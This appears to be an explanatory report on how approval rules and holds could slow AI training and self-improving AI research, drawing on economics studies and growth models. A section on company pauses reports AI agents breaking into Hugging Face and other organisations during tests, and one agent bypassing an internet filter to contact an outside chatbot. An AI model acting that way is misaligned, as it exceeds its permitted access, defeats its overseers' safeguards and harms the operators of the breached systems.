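When the GPT-5.6 restrictions became public, the commentator Andrew Curran argued that they would slow the release of models but not their training. Mowshowitz agrees. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months and starts training the next one immediately. If the government holds each model for a month before release, the public gets every model a month late, but the developer still finishes four a year. If the government instead takes a month to approve each training run, the developer finishes only three a year, because each delay also pushes back every later model.

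Curran also expects the gap between public models and those inside the companies to widen. If AI progress sped up, a one-month hold would leave public models further behind in ability, and only the developer could use the better model during that month.

One objection is that sales help to pay for research. There is no public figure for what Anthropic lost in the shutdown, but customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which would have limited the loss. A company valued at $965 billion can also usually borrow or raise enough money to get through a few weeks. Mowshowitz thinks the first few weeks of a review do little harm, because companies need some of that time to prepare a launch. A six-month hold on every model would be much harder to finance, especially for a smaller developer.

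Users also find faults that the developer missed. For example, Anthropic needs to see real coding requests to learn which harmless ones its new classifier blocks by mistake. A hold delays this learning, but the delay matters less for AI research, because the company's own researchers can test the model on the work they want it to do.

Reviews also take staff and computing power that could otherwise go to research. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It then promised the government dedicated staff and a "significant" amount of computing power. These demands recur with each new model, though Anthropic would have done some of the safety work without pressure from officials. But a hold on a release could also free computing power for research, because the developer can run experiments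 on the chips it would have used to serve customers.

The events of June fit Curran's argument but are weak evidence for it. The order lasted 18 days, about a fifth of a typical three-month training run, and began after the models were finished. Outsiders might not be able to detect a delay to Anthropic's next model, because companies don't publish their training schedules. Two interventions also can't show how developers would behave if they expected a long hold on every model. They might invest less in models they could not sell, and the hold would then slow training after all.

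### The company pauses of August and September

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) of models it was preparing to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

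Anthropic had also found that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and stopped external cyber evaluations.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed a filter on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the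 planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses came much closer to stopping the software loop than the government's interventions did. A model that can't use tools can't run experiments or edit a large codebase, so the September pause would have affected AI research inside the company as well as training. It is not entirely clear from the statement whether OpenAI also stopped training that involved no tools.

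The companies could act quickly because they controlled the computers and knew what was running on them. They could also choose which work to exempt and when to resume, while their competitors continued. To impose the same pause on every developer, a government would need legal power over training and internal use, and a way to check that the work had stopped.

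## Statistical studies of regulation and innovation

Many rules in other industries have lasted long enough for economists to measure their effects, unlike the interventions of 2026. In studies of individual rule changes, costly approval and privacy rules reduced the number of new products, especially from small firms. The evidence that regulation slows the whole economy is weaker. Also, most of these studies concern products on sale, while the software loop depends on work inside the developer.

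### How RegData counts rules

Many of the broad studies use RegData, a database that began at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. A program searches the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the federal rules in force, and counts the uses of "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". QuantGov, the project that publishes the data, describes the total in its *RegData U.S. 4.1 User Guide* as a proxy for the number of restrictions.

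A second program estimates which industries each part of the code affects. Its makers trained it on official descriptions of each industry and on past notices that named the industries they covered, as Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) explain in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* The program multiplies the number of binding words in a text by the probability that the text is about a given industry. For example, if a rule on solvents contains 200 binding words and the program assigns a 30% probability that it concerns chipmakers, the rule adds 60 to the chipmakers' total.

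Binding words in all federal rules rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024, according to the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026). McLaughlin (2026), one of RegData's creators, finds that the total fell by 9,751, or 0.87%, in the first year of President Trump's second term. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, shrank much more, from 107,262 pages in 2024 to 61,584 in 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats*. It publishes new rules and notices, so it can shrink quickly while almost all the old rules stay in force.

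### The spread between industries

By this measure, chemicals is one of the most regulated industries and computing one of the least.

| Industry | Binding words in federal rules | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Over 100,000 | 2021 |
| Utilities, including electric power | 52,175 | 2017 |
| Machinery | Less than half the chemicals total | 2016 |
| Computers and electronics, including chips | About 1,200 | Average over several years |
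| Data processing and hosting | About 300 | Average over several years |

The chemicals figure comes from the American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby, which says it is about 10% of all federal restrictions. The utilities figure is from QuantGov (2021). Electric power ranked second among all industries in 2014, behind oil and coal products, in an earlier Mercatus Center ranking. The limit for machinery follows from *Regulatory Accumulation in the Manufacturing Sector* (McLaughlin, Nelson and Sherouse), which lists the five most regulated types of manufacturing. Machinery was not among them, and the third and fourth each had less than half as many restrictions as chemicals.

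Software and medical devices do not have their own rows because most studies use broad industry groups. The official classification puts software publishers with newspapers, and makers of medical equipment with makers of toys and jewellery.

The ranking of the industries is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. QuantGov's *RegData U.S. 5.0 User Guide* warns researchers not to mix editions, because a new method changed the industry figures significantly. The edition that produced the two computing figures seems to give low counts. In the older edition that Goldschlag and Tabarrok used, no industry scored below about 4,400 in any year.

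Finer categories produce some odd results. Makers of dyes and pigments faced more than 85,000 restrictions in 2016, almost as many as oil refineries. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this may be because dyes have many uses, including in food and medical imaging. If so, the total may include many rules that mainly concern the dye makers' customers.

Federal counts also leave out state rules, such as the New York rules that required Micron's chip factory to pass an environmental review. California's regulations contained almost 396,000 binding words and New York's just over 300,000 when the Mercatus Center collected them between 2015 and 2019.

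### Why word counts miss the most important rules

A word count treats a ban on selling a drug without approval the same as a requirement to keep records. The Mercatus Center acknowledges that regulations differ in their effect on the economy, but RegData doesn't weight them by cost or delay.

The amount of regulation an agency has can be a misleading guide to how long companies wait for its approval. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's ranking of federal agencies gives the Environmental Protection Agency, which has the most regulation, a score of 100. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, scores 37, and the FDA scores only 7. A ranking by waiting time would put the FDA above OSHA, because a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA agrees but can switch on a factory robot without asking OSHA.

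The count of binding words can miss a gate altogether. The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 with a letter to one company, which added nothing to the Code of Federal Regulations. The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act would probably add few binding words, but it could stop a developer's training for months. The count can also rise when an exemption shortens the wait, as when an agency lets some exporters skip a licence if they meet ten conditions.

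Another approach is to measure the work that rules create. Estimates for 2002 to 2014, based on job descriptions and a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, suggest the average American firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance. But these estimates don't measure how long firms wait for officials' decisions.

### Regulation and economic growth

Between 1997 and 2010, output per worker rose by 63% in the least regulated American industries and by 33% in the most regulated. This doesn't show that regulation caused the difference. Computer makers became far more productive because chips improved, and they would probably have outpaced oil refiners under any rules.

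Growth can also lead to regulation. The Mercatus Center's *Industry Size and Regulation* finds that larger industries attract more state rules, possibly because the fixed costs of a regulatory system are only worth paying for a large industry. Similarly, new laws and other official actions on AI rose from about one every seven months to one a month after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A simple comparison over time would therefore link more regulation with faster AI progress.

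Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto tried to isolate the effect of regulation in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020). They combined RegData with economic data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012 and used both to fit a growth model in which firms invest in better products and methods. In such a model, a rule that discourages investment today also lowers output years later, because later improvements build on earlier ones. They estimate that the increase in federal regulation after 1980 slowed economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, and that the economy would have been nearly 25% larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

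The estimate relies on a comparison with a hypothetical economy, so its accuracy depends on the model. It counts lost output but leaves out most of the benefits of regulation, such as cleaner air. The White House nevertheless uses the estimate to argue for deregulation, and puts the lost output at about $5.4 trillion in 2024 dollars.

Other estimates differ widely. John Dawson and John Seater (2013) measured regulation by the number of pages and put the loss at about two percentage points a year, more than twice as much. More recent work with RegData, covering 1998 to 2024, links one extra binding word per 1,000 words of rules with about 0.7% less output in the affected industry. According to The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019), the Congressional Research Service has warned of "conceptual and methodological hurdles" in estimates of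 total regulatory cost.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the same database and found no such damage, but they studied a different outcome, economic dynamism, which is how quickly businesses open, hire and shed jobs. New workplaces made up 13.7% of the American total in 1980 but only 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. If regulation were to blame, startups should have declined most in the industries that gained the most rules. They compared 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, adjusting for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected the whole economy, and found no significant link between regulation and startups, job creation or job losses. Dynamism had also declined in lightly regulated industries.

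This result doesn't rule out that regulation moderately reduces the startup rate. In the main estimate, doubling an industry's regulation is associated with a startup rate about half a percentage point higher, but the margin of error runs from about one point lower to almost two points higher. A one-point fall would equal half the decline in the startup rate between 1980 and the recession. The method also can't detect the effect of a rule that burdens every industry equally, because adjusting for economy-wide changes removes that effect.

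Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested for effects up to two years after regulation, so they may also have missed later ones. Fullenbaum and Richards (2020), in *The Impact of Regulatory Growth on Operating Costs*, found that new regulation raised costs in the same year and again four to five years later, which they attribute to compliance deadlines.

Both main findings could be right, because rules might discourage existing firms from investing in new products without changing how many new firms open. Any effect on existing firms would be more relevant to frontier AI, where a few established companies do most of the work.

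*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, studies French firms, which take on many extra labour duties when they reach 50 employees. They found that firms just below that size innovated less than others when demand for their products grew, apparently because they didn't want to cross the threshold. They estimate that the rules reduced innovation across France by about 5%, mostly by reducing small improvements rather than major inventions. This estimate depends on an economic model, although the drop just below 50 employees is visible in the data.

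Some American AI laws, such as California's SB 53, have size thresholds too. A smaller developer might limit its growth to stay below them, but the leading developers are already far above them.

### Medical devices that moved to a lighter approval class

Studies of a single rule change usually give better evidence of cause, because researchers can compare products the change affected with similar ones it didn't. Parker Rogers did this for medical devices in *Regulating the Innovators*. The FDA sometimes decides that a type of device is less risky than it had thought, and moves it from full approval to the simpler review for moderate-risk devices, or from that review to the lowest class, where most devices need no review before sale.

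The first of these moves can save a company a lot of money. In a 2010 survey of device makers led by Josh Makower, companies put the average cost of bringing a product to market at about $94 million with full approval and $31 million with the simpler review. Part of the difference exists because high-risk devices are harder to develop.

Rogers compared device types that changed class with types that did not, before and after each change. Patents and new products increased significantly in the types that changed class, especially among small and inexperienced firms. Prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably increase, and the rate of reported harm fell for some devices. Rogers suggests that firms took more care because lighter regulation left them more exposed to lawsuits.

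The main weakness is that the FDA chose which devices to move, and it presumably chose types that doctors had used for years and whose risks it understood. Removing the approval requirement for a completely new kind of device could turn out much worse. A new frontier model is more like a new kind of device, because its developer may not know what it can do until training is finished.

New kinds of device also wait longer. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first high-risk device of each type with the ones that followed. The first spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval, and technical novelty explained little of the difference. Waits became shorter after the FDA published objective guidelines on the evidence it wanted. The comparison includes only devices that won approval, so it leaves out companies that gave up.

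Stern's result suggests that a regulator reviewing AI models could save months by publishing its tests in advance. The federal framework of August 2026 is secret, so developers that can't read it wouldn't get this benefit. But published tests might not stay useful for long if each new model had abilities that they didn't cover.

### Apps and computing after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It adds costs and the risk of large fines for app developers, but doesn't make them wait for approval. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

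Many of the lost apps had few users. But developers can't easily tell in advance which app will succeed, so if half as many people try to make one, some popular apps never appear. The authors estimate that in the long run the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

These figures come mostly from comparing the store before and after the law. There was no good comparison group of unaffected apps, because most apps in the store were available in Europe. Google was also enforcing its own store rules more strictly in those years, which may explain some of the disappearances.

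Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng had a better comparison group in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024). They used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American firms. Some may have moved work to other providers or their own machines, which the records wouldn't show.

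The second study is closer to AI research because it measures computing, which developers need to train models. It shows that a rule can reduce the use of computing without limiting it directly. But the firms were mostly ordinary businesses and could cut back on data without giving up their main product. An AI developer has much stronger reasons to pay the extra cost.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban and other evidence on AI

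Italy was an early test of what happens when a government suddenly removes an AI tool. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They reported that the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time.

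The expanded version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and does not repeat the striking number. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Two working days is a very short period, and the amount of code someone posts publicly is a poor measure of useful work.

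Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin, Yibin Liu and Zhenghui Ni studied share prices during the same ban. Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had returns about 9% lower than those of less exposed companies. That is a large effect for a ban that many users could get around, and part of it may reflect investors' fear of stricter rules later.

The ban is now mostly of historical interest, because losing access to every capable model would be far more disruptive today. In 2023 programmers typically copied suggestions from a chatbot, whereas AI now writes most of the code at AI companies such as Anthropic.

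American export controls can show the effects of a true licensing requirement. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, compares American companies that supplied newly restricted Chinese customers with similar companies that didn't. The affected suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value and did not quickly replace those customers. However, the study measures the cost to sellers, and a chip company can lose sales in China without slowing its research.

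Laws aimed at frontier models, such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, are too recent for this kind of study.

### What carries over to AI research

The clearest effects in these studies are on small and new firms. Approval costs kept inexperienced companies out of medical devices, and privacy rules kept new apps out of the store. Frontier AI already has few new entrants because training a model costs so much. A costly approval rule could therefore strengthen the leading developers' position without slowing them much. It could slow progress more if important ideas would have come from small companies that the rule kept from starting.

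Very few studies deal with limits on research itself. One of the closest examples is President George W. Bush's decision in August 2001 to restrict federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured its effect by comparing how American and foreign scientists built on key discoveries in this field and in other new areas of biology. American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners then led a recovery.

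AI developers might adapt in similar ways, by moving research abroad or switching to methods that the rules don't cover. But the stem-cell policy only withdrew public money, so scientists could continue with private funds. A requirement to get permission before training would apply to privately funded work too. Leading AI developers also depend on a few very large data centres, which are harder to move than a small laboratory.

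The Italian programmers' quick recovery is an even weaker guide. Individuals can get around a national block with software that hides their location, but a company with thousands of employees and a data centre that inspectors can visit can't openly get around a government order.

Economists would also struggle to measure the effect of a new rule on frontier research. There are only a few leading developers, and a rule that covered all of them would leave no comparison group. Data on patents and product launches would miss better training methods that companies kept secret. Annual data would be too infrequent, because a developer can finish several models in a year.

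## Growth models: what an approval delay does to self-reinforcing progress

In a simple growth model, a fixed wait before each new AI model can do research matters more the faster AI is improving itself. In one example, a one-month review before every doubling of AI efficiency makes ten doublings take 27% longer if progress is speeding up, but only 7% longer if it is slowing down. If the review is required only before public release, it doesn't directly slow this self-improvement. By the latest rough estimate, AI doesn't yet contribute enough to its own development for progress to speed up without more researchers or chips, but its contribution is growing.

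### The growth equation

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones. He published it in 1995, and it implies that steady growth needs an ever larger research effort. Applied to AI, it describes the efficiency of AI software, S. If S doubles, a data centre can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The central equation is:

dS/dt = θ × R^λ × S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. R is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale. The other two symbols stand for obstacles to progress:

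- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. If β is 0, a fixed team can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is higher, each further percentage gain takes more work.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to S. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the research effort by 2^λ, but makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same as the returns parameter, r = λ/β, being above 1.

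Because of the same two effects, each doubling takes 2^β ÷ 2^λ times as long as the last one. Since β equals λ/r, this ratio equals 2^(−λ(1−1/r)).

Nobody knows r precisely. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. With λ at 1, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before if r is 1.2, 61% as long if r is 3.6, and almost three times as long if r is 0.4. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take about 15 months at the top of the range and almost 9,000 years at the bottom.

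### Ten doublings with and without a wait

The table is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. Six months is close to the recent pace. In most of the estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, efficiency grows threefold to tenfold a year, which means it doubles every four to eight months. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient.

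| Rule | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 148 | 38 | 15 |
| One-month review before every doubling | 158 | 48 | 25 |
| One-month review before public release only | 148 | 38 | 15 |
| A single two-year wait at the start | 172 | 62 | 39 |

The reviews add ten months in every case, which lengthens the total by 7% when r is 0.8, 27% when it is 1.2 and 66% when it is 3.6. When r is 1.2, the doublings shorten from six months to about two, so a month's review adds a sixth to the first doubling and almost half to the tenth. By the twentieth, the research would take about 20 days, less than the review.

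A review before public release leaves the total at 38 months because it doesn't delay internal use. The two-year wait is more like a permit for a new data centre, because the developer waits only once. Over ten doublings, it adds more delay than a one-month review of each doubling, but after 24 doublings the two would add the same amount. Progress may get that far, since the trillionfold gain that Davidson and colleagues consider possible would take about 40 doublings.

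A fixed wait inside the loop also sets a minimum length for each cycle. Without reviews, the model puts no limit on how fast progress can go, and efficiency in the middle case reaches infinity after about 55 months, though nobody expects that to happen. With reviews, efficiency can never double more than once a month. Ord expects a similar limit even without regulation. Progress would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, settle into a fast but steady exponential once the cycle couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. A compulsory review would start the steady phase sooner and make growth during it slower. But even one doubling a month would make AI about 4,000 times as efficient in a year.

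### How the design of a review changes the delay

The example assumes that all research stops during a review. If the developer can keep using the last approved model, which is half as efficient as the one under review, research continues at roughly half speed. Each month of review then delays progress by about half a month, so ten reviews would add about five months instead of ten.

Developers could also ask for approval less often. If they waited to combine two doublings in each new model, ten doublings would need only five reviews and take about 43 months. Requiring a review of each new model could therefore encourage bigger jumps between models, which might be harder to test.

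A regulator could avoid this by tying the rule to capability. Ord mentions two ways to do so, a pause whenever AI reaches a set level and a limit on how much capability may rise each month. A limit on the rate of increase adds little delay while progress is slow. In the example with r at 1.2, a limit of one doubling every three months would not affect the first seven doublings. It would add about two months to the first ten and about 20 months to the first 20, as much as the monthly reviews.

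The difficulty is measuring capability. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A legal speed limit would have to specify the scale, and developers would have a stake in the regulator's choice. Cycle times are easier to measure, and Ord suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report them.

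### The delay that training already causes

Self-reinforcing AI progress already includes a delay, because each new frontier model has to be trained. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, estimates how much this delay slows accelerating software progress. Its rough starting estimate is that, without retraining, software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because the developer uses one doubling to train an equally good model in half the time instead of making a better one. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

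A spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much bigger effect. It assumes that AI takes over all research suddenly, when training a model still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. Retraining then lengthens the explosion from five months to about 16. If the first training run takes 30 days, retraining only roughly doubles the time. Part of the slowdown comes from using half of the computing power for retraining, rather than from waiting.

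Better algorithms shorten training runs but not legal reviews, so the 20% estimate is probably too low for a review as long as a training run. But if the law required approval only for newly trained models, developers could keep improving finished ones during the wait. Forethought thinks such improvements might be large enough to allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch.

### When research also needs computing power

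The models so far assume that thinking is the only input that limits research. But AI researchers also run experiments, which need chips. If AI can replace some experiments with better thinking, a shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily stop the software loop. If it can't, a million new AI researchers would mostly wait for computer time.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what different values would mean for research on a fixed number of chips:

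- If σ is above 1, thinking can replace computing power well enough that the condition stays the same. Progress speeds up if r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter. Multiplying r by the share of research that depends on thinking must give more than 1.
- If σ is below 1, the supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress could keep speeding up only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves.

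If r is 1.2 and σ is 1, thinking would have to account for more than five-sixths of the research input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, r would have to be above 3, close to the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. This assumes that r measures the return on thinking and computing power together.

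Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. The companies bought much more computing power, which gave an estimate of 2.58 and suggested that computing power and employees replace each other easily.

The result reversed when they counted experiments close to the size of a frontier model instead of raw computing power. Frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though chips became cheaper. The estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

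The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio was different but steady, but if it changed over the years, both versions' estimates could be wrong.

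Those who expect an explosion argue that more careful researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that such workarounds could allow a runaway loop despite the cost of experiments. Sceptics reply that some ideas work in a small model but fail in a large one, so developers eventually have to test them at full size. Small experiments would remove the bottleneck only if AI kept getting better at using them to predict how large models will perform, because a one-time improvement wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions.

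The question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that limited computing power for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves this out of its model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could test for this bottleneck by randomly varying teams' staff and computing power. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

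If more thinking can't make up for missing computing power, chip licences and data-centre permits slow the software loop more when they cause a larger shortage. In Rystad Energy's scenario with the longest American pauses, computing power falls 4% short, which would slow research by at most about 4% if research lost the same share as other uses. A Chinese developer that can get only a small fraction of the chips it wants could lose far more.

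### Limits on the size of training runs

Some proposals would require approval only for training runs above a certain size. Whether developers could keep improving their models below that size depends on the kind of progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

In the extreme case, new methods would be useful only in ever larger training runs. A size limit would then eventually stop progress, even if researchers kept inventing them. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were planning to build large models. Under a strict limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit smaller ones.

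A size limit could even make some research easier. If frontier models stopped growing, a developer could use each new batch of chips to run more experiments close to frontier size, which would relieve the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Limiting both training runs and chips would therefore slow research more reliably than limiting training runs alone.

### Weak links in the economy

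Approval rules can hold back total output even while AI capability rises quickly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains this with weak links, tasks that limit everything that depends on them. Computers can do enormous calculations in an instant, but people still decide which ones are worth doing. Growth speeds up a lot only after machines take over the vast majority of these tasks.

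Jones focuses mainly on tasks that machines can't yet do, but a legal requirement for approval can limit growth in the same way. Even if AI could design a good drug in an afternoon, patients would still have to wait for trials and approval, so the drug industry could grow only as fast as its trials allowed.

A simple formula shows how much approval rules could limit growth. Suppose they prevent any productivity gain in sectors that make up a share g of the economy, while AI makes the rest a times as productive. If the two parts are fairly poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one half), total output becomes 1 ÷ (g + (1−g)/a) times its present level. With g at 30%, output rises 2.7-fold when the other sectors become ten times as productive, and only 3.3-fold when they become a thousand times as productive. Similarly, software is about 2% of American output, so even an unlimited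 supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a more detailed model to American data. The paper is a draft, so its numbers may change. They find that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. They estimate that automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's summary, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Even so, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 in one of Jones and Tonetti's projections, and a growth explosion may not be visible until after 2100, according to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

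In their fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, because it assumes that machines will take over the remaining tasks much earlier. If that is right, approval rules would account for a larger share of what holds back growth, because fewer of the weak links would be technological.

Slow economic growth wouldn't necessarily slow AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Progress on the narrow ones could speed up while the economy hardly changes. This is more likely for work that a computer can check quickly, such as code and mathematics.

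The economy still affects the loop through the money available for research. In the equations, this effect depends on how much output rises when AI becomes more capable. Approval requirements in medicine, transport and other industries reduce that increase. If output did not rise at all, only the direct loop from better AI to better algorithms would remain. Strict rules on the use of AI could therefore slow an explosion that depended on sales, but not one that could sustain itself on existing chips.

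### Weak links inside the laboratory

AI research has weak links of its own. Suppose a model needs two computing processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process costs almost nothing, improving it further hardly reduces the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a time and then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

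A rule that reserves a step for people could have a similar effect. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI gradually reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If a law required a qualified person to check every training run, that share could never reach zero. A one-day check might make no difference when training takes three months, but if training took a week, the check would make each cycle noticeably longer unless developers could do other useful work while waiting.

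### Whether the loops are strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI now helps its own research enough for progress to speed up without more people or computing power. They multiply three numbers and look for a result above 1:

- How fast efficiency grows compared with research input. They use 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- How much more capable a model becomes as efficiency rises. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.
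- How much more productive research becomes with each extra point. This is the least certain of the three.

With these figures, the loop continues only if each doubling of efficiency roughly doubles the research input. A doubling brings only about 4.5 points, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to have been lower than 15% a point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their reported gain works out at about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

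The comparison could be off in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all research by the same amount. But the 9% is an average, and recent models seem to add more per point than older ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

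The threshold also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. The highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, if research input still tripled each year, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research input has probably grown faster than that recently, which would raise the threshold again.

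In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note about the paper, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop is still below the threshold, and even weaker evidence that it will stay there.

It is hard to decide when a review should begin, because Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove whether an explosion will follow. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), an AI system can start to amplify its own progress before anyone sees that progress speed up. A law that took effect only after clear evidence of acceleration could therefore come several cycles late.

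### What the models leave out

Most of these models have no equation for regulation, although Erdil and Besiroglu count it among the main reasons growth might not explode. Treating approval as a fixed delay is a simplification, because a regulator can also refuse. If it rejected an AI model late in the process, the developer might lose the months spent on training as well as the time spent waiting.

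The length of the review could also change. In the example with r at 1.2, a developer applies about every seven months at first and about every three months by the tenth doubling. An agency with a fixed number of staff would fall behind, so a one-month review might become a three-month one. AI could shorten the review by helping the agency run tests and read applications, but only if the law let the agency decide sooner when it finished the work sooner.

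The equations describe either one developer or all developers together, so they leave out competition. Suppose two developers start at the same level, with r at 1.2, and only one of them needs monthly reviews. After 38 months, the unreviewed developer finishes its tenth doubling, while the reviewed one has just finished its seventh and is ten months behind and one-eighth as efficient. If only one country required reviews, developers elsewhere could take the lead, as long as they had enough chips.

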